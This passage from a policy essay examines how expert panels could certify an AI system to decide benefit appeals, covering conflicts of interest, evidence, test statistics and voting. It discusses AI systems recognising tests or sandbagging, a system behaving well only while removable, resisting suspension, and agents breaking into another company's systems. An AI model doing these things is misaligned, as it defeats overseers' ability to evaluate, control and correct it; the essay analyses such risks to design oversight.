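*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) provides the best evidence on financial ties. It compares the declared interests of 1,379 committee members with 15,739 votes they cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, voted for the sponsor more often than members without ties (odds ratio 1.49). The odds ratio was 4.97 for members who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members without ties.

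Odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. If a member without ties has a 40% chance of voting yes, her odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 1.49 gives about 0.99, which is a 50% chance. Multiplying them by 4.97 instead gives a 77% chance.

Suppose an AI panel has seven members who vote independently, each with a 40% chance of voting to certify. A majority will vote to certify about 29% of the time. If three of the seven have ties only to the developer, and those ties affect votes as they seemed to at the FDA, the figure rises to about 37%. If those three sit on the developer's advisory board, it rises to about 63%.

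These sums hold only if the ties cause the votes, which the study could not establish. A drug company may invite doctors to advise it because they already like its drug. The finding about multiple ties may arise because a doctor who advises several rivals gains little by favouring one of them, or because the companies all hire the same leading specialists, who would have judged the drug on its merits anyway.

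An earlier study by Peter Lurie's group at Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, covered 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004 and found only a "weak relationship" between some conflicts of interest and votes, Pink Sheet reported. Excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. A more detailed study for the FDA in 2009 found no statistically significant relationship, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). Pham-Kanter analysed far more votes and separated exclusive ties from mixed ones. If only exclusive ties bias votes, grouping all ties together can easily hide the effect.

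Panelists with conflicts of interest have occasionally decided a vote. In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether two painkillers linked to heart problems, Bextra and Vioxx, should be on the market. It backed Bextra by 17 to 13 and Vioxx by 17 to 15. Ten of the advisers had ties to the companies involved, and they voted 9 to 1 in favour of each drug. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the committee would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx without them.

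### Money that arrives later

A company can wait to pay an adviser until after she votes. The journal Science examined 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. Over nearly four years, 40 of them each received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and seven received more than $1 million. The FDA asks advisers about prospective employers but not about payments they might expect.

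One of the physicians, cardiologist Jonathan Halperin, voted in 2010 for AstraZeneca's blood-clot drug Brilinta. AstraZeneca later reported nearly $2 million in research payments connected with him. Halperin told Science that the money went to Duke University for a study, that he did not personally benefit, and that no expectation of payment had influenced his vote. But he agreed that hopes of future rewards could bias people.

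Companies want to work with the same prominent specialists the FDA wants on its committees, so these figures don't show that companies were rewarding friendly votes. But an adviser who knows that most of her colleagues earn money from the industry has a reason to stay on good terms with it. AI researchers who might one day want a job at a leading developer have the same reason.

The investigation also found that the FDA relied largely on an honour system. Eleven of the 17 physicians who received the most money after voting had acknowledged support from competing companies in journal articles published around the time they served. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these apparent conflicts.

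Members who represent the public can have conflicts too. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined 234 FDA meetings held from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group took money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The FDA's form mentions such interests under "Other Involvements", in a section that fills about 2% of the form. The study doesn't measure whether these representatives voted differently, but its findings are a good reason for a legislature to check who funds a claimants' association before letting it nominate panelists.

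### Rules for the EU and UN panels

*Article 68* of the EU AI Act requires members of the EU's scientific panel to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Each member must publish a declaration of interests. In *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the Future of Life Institute asked for a two-week deadline for publishing these declarations.

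The rule is broad because a provider need not be a company or charge money. A university that puts its own AI tool into service could count as one, although few people would want to exclude all its professors. The article also leaves open whether a research grant, or a job that ended last year, makes someone dependent on a provider. The officials who apply the rule have to decide how strict it is.

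The UN relies on disclosure to manage panelists' conflicts of interest. Its resolution (UN General Assembly, 2025) requires candidates to declare all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members to keep their declarations up to date. The rule does not bar employees of AI companies. Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. On the United Nations list, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. Others have ties to companies elsewhere, such as Román Orús, a co-founder of Multiverse Computing in Spain.

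The members serve in a personal capacity, so a Google researcher doesn't speak for Google. But the UN doesn't pay them, according to its *Open Call for Candidates*, so most presumably earn a salary elsewhere. Disclosing such ties may be enough for a 40-member panel that summarises research, where four people can't outvote the other 36, but the same four would be a majority on a certifying panel of seven.

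### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (July 2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained that the panel's first report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They wanted the panel to follow the European Medicines Agency, which publishes members' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

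A second argument followed in September, when the panel published a brief about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief treated this mainly as a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents pursued aims their makers did not intend. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that this shifts the blame from the company to the model. Their criticism goes a little too far, since they acknowledge that the brief mentions deliberate corporate choices and discusses civil liability.

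Such a disagreement can arise even if nobody has taken money, because researchers who study misalignment may be quick to see it, and specialists in corporate responsibility may be just as quick to see misconduct. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, also disclosed in July that she had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the panel.

On 25 September, Byline Times published an investigation into the panel's links with donors. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies it had assessed. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

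The alleged ties run indirectly, through donors. How much they matter would depend on whether a donor still stood to gain from the company's success and how much a member's work depended on that donor. The acknowledgement doesn't establish that the ties changed anything the panel wrote, or that anyone broke its rules, which require members to disclose conflicts but don't forbid them. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating the candidates and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where necessary. If so, publishing the declarations and recusals would answer many of the critics, because outsiders could compare them with what each member worked on.

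### What exclusion costs

Barring everyone with ties to AI developers from the panels would settle most of these arguments, but it would remove many of the people who know most about the strongest AI systems. Only the developers' staff have trained these systems, and much of what they have learned is secret.

The FDA's experience shows that excluding experts with financial conflicts can seriously reduce a committee's expertise. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* studied an act of Congress that effectively kept them off the agency's drug committees. The members' average expertise fell sharply, and the committees unexpectedly became more likely to vote for approval. The study also found little significant evidence that members voted in their own financial interests, which conflicts with Pham-Kanter's result for exclusive ties. Even if she is right about the bias, excluding conflicted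 experts may not make a committee stricter, because their replacements may miss problems that a specialist would have noticed.

An insider is more useful to the panel than an outsider if her better chance of spotting a dangerous flaw outweighs her reluctance to report it. Suppose she has a 70% chance of spotting the flaw but, out of loyalty to her employer, would report it only 60% of the time. The panel then has a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of hearing about the flaw from her. An outsider who has a 30% chance of spotting it and would always report it is less useful. But if the insider would report it only 40% of the time, the chance of hearing about it from her drops to 28%, and the outsider is slightly more useful.

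### Using insiders without letting them decide

The panel can get much of the benefit of an insider's knowledge by hearing her as a witness who has no vote. She can explain how the developer trained the system, and the members can discount what she says. She may answer only the questions they ask, so some voting members must know enough to ask good ones. Engineers from rival companies could help, since they understand similar systems and have a strong incentive to point out flaws.

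Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed combining these approaches. Companies would sit on a separate advisory council, and each working group could include at most three experts with ties to industry. That would suit a body that writes reports, but three such experts would be far too many on a certifying panel with seven votes.

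Panels could also use experts with ties to several AI developers, since Pham-Kanter found no bias among people with links to several drug firms. This might work when AI companies are competing for one contract. It would work less well for the first certificate that lets any AI system run a ministry, because every developer would profit from the precedent. An expert who advises all of them would have a stronger reason to approve the system than an expert who advises only one.

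A cooling-off period addresses conflicts of interest from panelists' past and future jobs. Some medical organisations ask people who write treatment guidelines to avoid financial relationships with affected companies for a time afterwards. A long gap before service is a bigger problem in AI than in medicine, because knowledge of AI goes out of date faster. It would make sense to require a short gap before joining a panel and a longer one after leaving it, when the panelist's knowledge no longer affects the verdict.

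Public funding would make members less dependent on developers. Paying seven experts $500,000 each for a year would cost $3.5 million, which is not much for a decision about who runs a public service. But public money would tie them to the government, which may badly want a particular verdict. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling contributions to the UN panel so that no single donor pays for a particular piece of work.

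Even well-run public programmes can leave doubts about their advisers' interests. Yoshua Bengio sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British government programme that funds AI safety research. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the non-profit he founded, for a project he leads. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing which projects to fund, but did not answer when asked what interests board members had declared. Kahl directs these questions at the institution and makes no allegation against Bengio.

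Parliament could bar voting members of the benefit appeals panel from working for, owning shares in or taking research funding from any AI developer, and pay them properly while they serve. Engineers from the developer and its rivals would testify but not vote. Members would publish their interests, including intellectual ones, and accept no money from developers for two years after they leave. Some of the best candidates would refuse these terms, because two years' salary at an AI company could be far more than Parliament would pay them.

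## The evidence a panel could examine

A panelist who has never taken money from an AI developer may still depend on that developer for almost everything she knows about its system. The developer trained the system, ran most of the tests and usually decides which results outsiders see.

### What other panels have to go on

An FDA committee also relies on evidence from an interested company, because drug makers pay for the trials of their own products. But they run those trials under rules set by others. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, and often neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. The company states in advance which outcome will count as success. It then gives the FDA the records of individual patients, so the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis. The drug tested in the trial is also essentially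 the same one that patients will take.

The IPCC reviews published research rather than running its own trials. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change cited more than 14,000 papers. Many came from competing groups, which can check a satellite record against thermometers and ocean buoys. If one group makes a mistake, another has a good chance of finding it.

A panel on the benefit appeals system would have much less evidence. No large body of independent research would exist on that system, and the developer might update it between testing and deployment. The panel would also need a measured error rate for the officials who decide appeals now, to judge whether an error rate of, say, 3% was better or worse.

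Engineers can estimate the risk of an accident they can't stage by breaking it down into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of this method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. If a pump fails once in 1,000 attempts and its back-up once in 100, and the two fail independently, both will fail about once in 100,000 attempts.

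The method needs a fairly complete list of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended setting, where its errors may also be hard to see. One adaptation they describe gives bands of risk and records every assumption. That would help a legislature, but a panel with a threshold of 0.90 would still have to turn the band into a number.

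### The gaps two international reports found

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in its preliminary report of July 2026 that AI companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own systems' safety. The law requires some disclosures, but the test data that government experts receive is mostly what developers choose to share. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess against rigorous common standards.

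Many of the tests are also becoming less informative. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, which leaves little room to distinguish between the strongest models. A model may also have memorised the answers to a public test during training. To prevent this, the benefits panel's charge called for past appeals that the developer had never seen. But if a tribunal had published its decisions online, the system might have learned from them without anyone at the company noticing.

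The UN panel wants evaluators to test the whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and users, because a model's score alone can overstate or understate how well the system works. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands of patients from blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A benefits system that reads English perfectly could refuse a Tigrinya speaker because of a mistranslated medical letter, and a test that used only letters written in English would not reveal the problem.

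The UN panel found little support for assuming that human supervisors will catch whatever the tests miss. It found that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, and that evidence on how well most governance measures work in practice is limited.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, is the second such assessment and had more than 100 contributing experts. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. It also found that developers often keep control of key information, according to CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

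The agreement between the two reports is slightly less impressive than it looks, since Bengio led one and co-chairs the panel behind the other, and both reports draw on much of the same research. Tucker and colleagues complained in Tech Policy Press that the UN panel warns about developers assessing themselves, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers for its own claims about AI's abilities. The criticism is fair, but the panel had few alternatives, because outsiders can rarely test the strongest models before release.

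The UN panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may have to act on AI before they have good evidence, because waiting for it could mean acting too late. A certifying panel is in an easier position than most regulators. If the evidence on the benefits system is poor, the panel can refuse the certificate and officials will continue to decide appeals. A wrongful refusal may do great harm, but the country can still reverse the decision.

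### A proof and an attack on codes

Two groups of experts had much better evidence in late 2026, when they judged mathematical results produced by AI. In October, OpenAI gave one group, made up of five physicists, a 1,147-page proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Lausson (2026) reports in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* that mathematicians asked the physicists to publish the proof, but they refused to do so until they were sure it was right.

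OpenAI had supplied a version of its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, so the physicists didn't have to search every page for mistakes. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the hard part was finding out whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The physicists compared the theorem's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. OpenAI's first formal theorem was a little too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

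This kind of checking matters for other proofs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to such claims, explains that Lean code is an important signal but that readers should run further tests if an AI wrote the code.

The committee's secrecy was controversial. On 25 November it released all the remaining material from OpenAI, marked as unassessed. The physicists still thought a short check before release was valuable, but said that a group that withholds results shouldn't set the policy on withholding them. A certifying panel will face the same issue over a developer's test data, and its legislature should settle the rules beforehand.

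The second group dealt with lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and may protect data against future quantum computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shared a new attack and several other results with cryptographers on 16 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its assessment two weeks later. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the panel as newly formed, with 21 experts.

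CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the US standards that use lattices. With help from AI models, CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The group expected someone to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements would reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

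The group also had to judge what Anthropic had failed to find. The company reported no better attack on lattices that lack a special algebraic structure, and it had results that strengthened the theory behind them. The group counted this as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure. But a failed attack is informative only if the attacker tried hard, and the group urged AI companies to share which attacks they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort each attempt had taken.

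Even a long record of failed attacks can mislead a panel. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. They also announced in that statement that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always been there. Similarly, a more capable attacker might corrupt an AI system that has resisted every previous attempt.

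Both groups were judging mathematics, in which a person or a computer can check an argument one line at a time. Fitness to govern can't be proved this way, because it isn't a mathematical statement. A programmer might prove that the benefits software never refuses a claim without recording a reason, but not that the reason is a good one. The panel would still have to compare what a developer has shown with what it has announced, as the physicists spent so much of their time doing. A developer may have shown that its system stops when an engineer suspends it in a laboratory. That is a much weaker claim than that the system would give up a ministry when a new government dismissed it.

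### What a spotless record shows

Without a proof, the panel has to rely mainly on tests. As with a panel's own record of certificates, a run without failures means little unless it is long. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make this chance just 5%:

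(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the system made a million decisions a year, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a year. To bring the bound down to ten failures a year, the panel would need 300,000 trials without a failure. If three judges had to decide each test case, as in the charge for the benefits panel, and each judge decided ten cases a day, the work would take one judge roughly 400 years. Four hundred judges could finish it in a year, but that would leave the tribunals with few judges to hear real appeals.

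The same formula shows a weakness in that charge, which requires 50 surprise suspensions and fails the system if it resists even one. A system that passes could still resist almost 6% of suspensions. If the agency suspended such a system 20 times in a year, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 70%. Suspensions are easy to test, so Parliament could ask for 3,000 of them.

A random sample may also include too few appeals from a small group of claimants to measure the system's error rate for that group precisely. If 200 of the 2,000 test appeals come from people writing in a second language and the system wrongly refuses eight of those appeals, its error rate for the group is 4%, inside the limit of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The panel should therefore include more of these appeals than a random sample would.

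This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the system's future work. The 3,000 appeals might fall into only 60 common types, with the system treating every appeal of one type alike. The panel would then have closer to 60 trials, and the bound would be about 5%.

Rare crises undermine the assumption more. Suppose one appeal in 10,000 comes from a disaster, such as a flood that destroys medical records, and the system treats a missing record as a reason to refuse. A random sample of 3,000 appeals has about a 74% chance of containing no such case, while a million appeals would contain about 100. The system could get all 100 wrong and still have an overall failure rate well below the bound, but the failures would happen together and affect people who had just lost their homes.

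Conditions can also change after the test. Parliament might redefine disability, or claimants' advisers might discover which phrases the system favours and put them in every letter. The old appeals would then no longer be a sample of the new ones, so the formula would give no bound on the new failure rate. Human officials struggle with new laws too, but they tend to make different mistakes from one another and can discuss difficult cases, while a single system may make the same mistake in every similar case.

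The panel can partly make up for this by testing the system on invented disasters, and it can learn a lot from the failures it finds. But it can't turn the results into an overall failure rate unless it knows how often each kind of disaster will happen, and it won't think of every kind.

### Asking the same question twice

A test that asks a system each question only once can't show how often its answers change, even if the system answers 97% of the questions correctly.

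If an AI system answers a question correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will answer that question correctly five times in a row only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

A chatbot user who gets an occasional bad answer may only have to ask again, but a benefits claimant usually gets one decision. Two people with the same illness and income could get opposite results because one wrote "can't walk far" and the other "struggles to walk far". Even a system with an average accuracy of 97% could be unfair in this way. The benefits panel should therefore run each appeal through the AI several times, reword some of the letters and report how often the outcome changes.

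The system should also get each appeal in its original form. A panel that typed up old appeals would miss any errors the system makes in reading scanned forms and handwritten notes.

### When the system recognises a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI system can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Some models distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The UN panel adds that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either on instruction or by its own choice.

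This can ruin the evidence however many trials the panel runs. Suppose the panel thinks before testing that a system is 75% likely to be fit, and that a fit system would pass 98% of the time. If an unfit system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability of fitness to

(0.75 × 0.98) / (0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.05) ≈ 0.98

which is comfortably above the threshold of 0.90. But if an unfit system often recognises the test and behaves well, it might pass 80% of the time. Replacing 0.05 with 0.80 gives a probability of only about 0.79, and the panel should refuse. The same pass would justify a certificate in one case and not in the other, and the panel would have to guess which case it was in.

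Making tests look like ordinary work helps, for example by mixing test appeals with real ones. Researchers can also look inside the model. The UN panel describes programs that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. These programs are promising, but they also make mistakes, and outsiders can't use them on a closed model without much deeper access than companies normally give.

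Bengio said in a United Nations press release that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Drug regulators don't have guarantees either, but they have good reasons to expect that a drug will act in the next thousand patients much as it did in the last thousand. A panel that suspects a system of behaving well only because it is being tested has no comparable reason to expect the same behavior once the system governs.

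### Access inside the companies

Leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models above certain risk levels. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that they define those levels themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. A certifying panel could check a developer's judgements much better if it had its own evaluators working inside the company.

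An evaluator working inside the company could ask an engineer why a test was dropped, and might hear about a failure that nobody wrote down. But if her access depended on the company's agreement, the company could revoke it when she found something embarrassing. It might also insist on a scope that left out the question the panel most needed to ask, or on removing confidential passages from her report. The panel would have to see those passages before relying on the report.

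Government bank examiners are in a stronger position because the law gives them their power and a bank can't refuse to admit them. A legislature could protect the panel's evaluators in the same way, by making their access a condition of applying for a certificate.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the scientific panel can ask the European Commission to demand information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. A request needs the support of a third of the panel's members, or 20 of the 60, so a minority with suspicions can look for evidence even if most members are satisfied. However, the panel can't compel a company by itself, because the Commission decides whether to send the demand.

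A certifying panel of seven could have a similar rule that let any three members request a document or a new test. A majority that wanted to approve the system then couldn't stop the others from looking for its flaws. Members could abuse this power by delaying a system they disliked, so the statute might limit how many requests each member could support.

The most useful evidence a panel could request would be a complete record of the developer's tests, including the abandoned ones. If an unfit version of a system has a 10% chance of passing a test, a developer that tries 20 slightly different unfit versions has about an 88% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). A panel that sees only the successful version will be far too impressed. American law requires drug companies to register most of their trials publicly, partly so that they can't hide the failures. A panel could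 similarly count a test result only if the developer had registered the test with it beforehand.

### A trial in limited office

The panel could also watch the system do the job. In the first stage, the benefits system would decide real appeals in secret while human officials made the decisions that counted. Nobody could lose an income because of its mistakes, and the appeals would be new, so it couldn't have memorised them. But the panel couldn't see how claimants would respond to the system's decisions, because those decisions wouldn't take effect.

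In the second stage, the agency would randomly assign some appeals to the system and the rest to officials. Independent judges would then review a sample without knowing who had decided each case. This stage most resembles a drug trial, and it would be the first to show whether the system was better than the officials it might replace. If officials wrongly refuse 4% of claimants and the system 3%, the judges would have to review about 5,300 appeals from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

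The trial would need rules for stopping early if the system did badly, and a quick route to a human tribunal. Claimants should also be able to choose an official instead, although this would make the results harder to interpret. If people with complicated cases tended to refuse the system, it would appear to do well because its cases were easier.

A good trial could justify giving the system more appeals, or moving it to a similar kind of benefit. It would be much weaker evidence for giving the system power over public spending, and weaker still if nobody could remove it afterwards. Throughout the trial, the agency could have switched the system off the same day, so a system whose goal was to stay in office would have had good reason to behave as well as a fit one. The panel could find out which kind it had by making the system irremovable, but by then it would be too late to refuse the certificate.

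## Combining the members' judgements into one verdict

Seven panelists can watch the same trial of the benefits system and disagree about how likely it is to stay within its limits. Parliament has asked them for one probability, and they may certify the system only if that probability is above 0.90. Suppose four estimate 0.93, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.91, while the other three, who have noticed that the system handles missing records badly, estimate 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40.

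### From seven opinions to one

In a majority vote, each member compares her own figure with 0.90 and votes yes or no. The system passes 4 to 3. The count shows that the panel was split, but not that all four yes votes came from figures close to 0.90 or that one member expected the system to fail.

If a supermajority rule required five yes votes, the system would fail. Such a rule reduces false certifications but increases wrongful refusals. Parliament already allowed for the greater harm of false certification when it set the threshold at 0.90, so requiring a supermajority counts that harm twice. Unless the panel publishes the vote count, people will also assume that most members favoured refusal.

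The panel could instead pool the seven figures. Their average is 0.74, so the system fails, but seven members who all said 0.74 would have produced the same result. The median, or middle figure, is 0.91, so the system passes, and it would still pass if the three doubters had all said 0.01. Averaging the odds instead of the probabilities gives 0.88. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a similar problem with a large survey of AI researchers, where analysts have to make several judgement calls to combine many answers into one curve. Parliament should fix the rule before the members give their figures, since anyone choosing it afterwards could pick the rule that gives the verdict they want.

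Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If six members say 0.93 and the seventh gives her true estimate of 0.75, the average is just above 0.90. She can block the certificate by saying 0.70 instead, which brings the average just below 0.90. Some panels, such as the IPCC, avoid votes and averages, but a certifier must decide yes or no.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which Mulligan used in his defence of epistocracy. The theorem assumes that each member has the same better-than-even chance of choosing the correct answer from two options, and that members' mistakes are independent, so one member's error doesn't make another's more likely. Under those assumptions, adding members makes the majority more reliable.

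For eleven members who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least six are right is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11

which comes to about 0.92. Eleven mediocre judges make one quite good one.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, say the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems is that an objectively correct answer exists. This assumption is reasonable for a question about error rates. But if the panel is voting on whether a system's aims are acceptable, there may be no correct answer for the majority to find.

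Independence is the bigger difficulty for a panel that keeps to factual questions. Suppose that in 30% of cases all eleven members rely on the same piece of evidence, so that they are all right together (70% of the time) or all wrong together. The chance of a correct majority falls to

0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.86

Adding members barely helps. Even a panel of thousands could not do better than 0.91, because in those 30% of cases all the members share the same opinion.

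Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels roughly fit this description, since their members all study one body of evidence. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), Dietrich and Spiekermann find a fundamental tension between the independence and the competence of voters. Members reading the same file may make independent mistakes in interpreting it. But if the file is misleading, each member is more likely to be wrong than right, and enlarging the panel makes a wrong verdict more likely.

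AI experts have several reasons to make the same mistakes. Many learned the field from the same papers and in a few university departments and companies. They judge progress by the same benchmarks, so if a model has memorised the answers to a popular test, everyone who trusts that test will overrate the model. They also often have to rely on one developer's account of what its system did in training. On the benefits panel, all seven members would probably base their probabilities on the same 2,000 test appeals. Parliament could reduce the problem by funding two or three members to design their own tests and letting them report their probabilities before seeing anyone else's.

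### What a certificate is worth

A panel can be right 90% of the time and still issue many bad certificates. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 200 are fit. If the panel correctly judges 90% of the fit systems and 90% of the unfit ones, it certifies 180 fit systems and 80 unfit ones. Only 180 of the 260 certified systems, or about 69%, are fit. Its refusals are much more reliable, since 720 of the 740 systems it turns down are unfit.

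This panel would need to be right about 97% of the time for nine in ten of its certificates to be sound. Members can easily confuse that requirement with Parliament's threshold. A member who reports a probability of 0.90 because the panel's tests are right 90% of the time overlooks the share of candidates that are unfit.

Nobody knows what share of submitted systems are fit. It might be well above 20% if developers apply only when they expect to pass. But if a certificate is worth billions, a company with a doubtful product may apply anyway.

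Requiring a supermajority makes a panel's certificates more reliable when its members err independently, but helps little when they share a source of error. Suppose at least eight of eleven members must vote yes, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the panel certifies 57% of fit systems but only 0.4% of unfit ones. With 200 fit candidates in 1,000, about 97% of the systems it certifies are fit. If the members share one source of error in 30% of cases, as before, that figure drops to about 62%, compared with 60% under a simple majority, because when all the members make the same mistake about an unfit system, they certify it 11 to 0.

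### How FDA committees changed their voting

Members can also lose their independence during the vote. Members of the FDA's advisory committees used to vote aloud, one after another. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." In August 2007 the agency switched to simultaneous voting, and members now press a button and explain their votes afterwards.

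Unanimous votes became much rarer after drug panels switched from sequential to simultaneous voting. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, examined 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. They found that panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted sequentially, but only 29% when they voted simultaneously. The drop doesn't prove that members had been copying each other, because the later drugs might have been harder to judge.

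Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to separate copying from other causes. In the model, each member forms a private opinion of a drug and has her own standard of proof. Some members vote on that opinion alone, while others also consider the votes they have already heard. Newham and Midjord used the simultaneous votes, which nobody could copy, to help estimate how accurate and cautious members were. They then used the order of yeses and noes in the sequential votes to estimate how many members were influenced by earlier voters.

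By one estimate, about half of FDA committee members who voted in sequence were influenced by earlier votes. But only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without hearing her colleagues. Earlier votes usually agreed with her own opinion or weren't strong enough to overturn it. On a committee of 13, about the average size, 9% is roughly one vote per question. Even that much herding can make a committee look much more united than it is. In Newham and Midjord's simulations of an evenly balanced question, it raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%, and the FDA is more likely to follow a unanimous committee.

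Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55% against 38%). A panel that meets once to certify one system would consist entirely of newcomers. Newham and Midjord also found that sequential voting does particularly badly when members' information is poor, which is likely with a new kind of AI.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. It covers 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016, using software to measure how widely each discussion ranged in meaning. Discussions became broader after the change, which accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity. Members also directed more of their questions to each other, and the quieter ones did more of the talking. The likely reason is that members who can't hear their colleagues' votes before casting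 their own have to find out what those colleagues think during the discussion.

The committees' advice may have improved too. Under the old procedure, 6 of the 70 drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most serious type of warning, the share that later needed one fell from 33% to 9%. The difference in withdrawals is too small to rule out chance. The fall in warnings is more convincing, but other causes are possible. Every committee switched procedures on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time.

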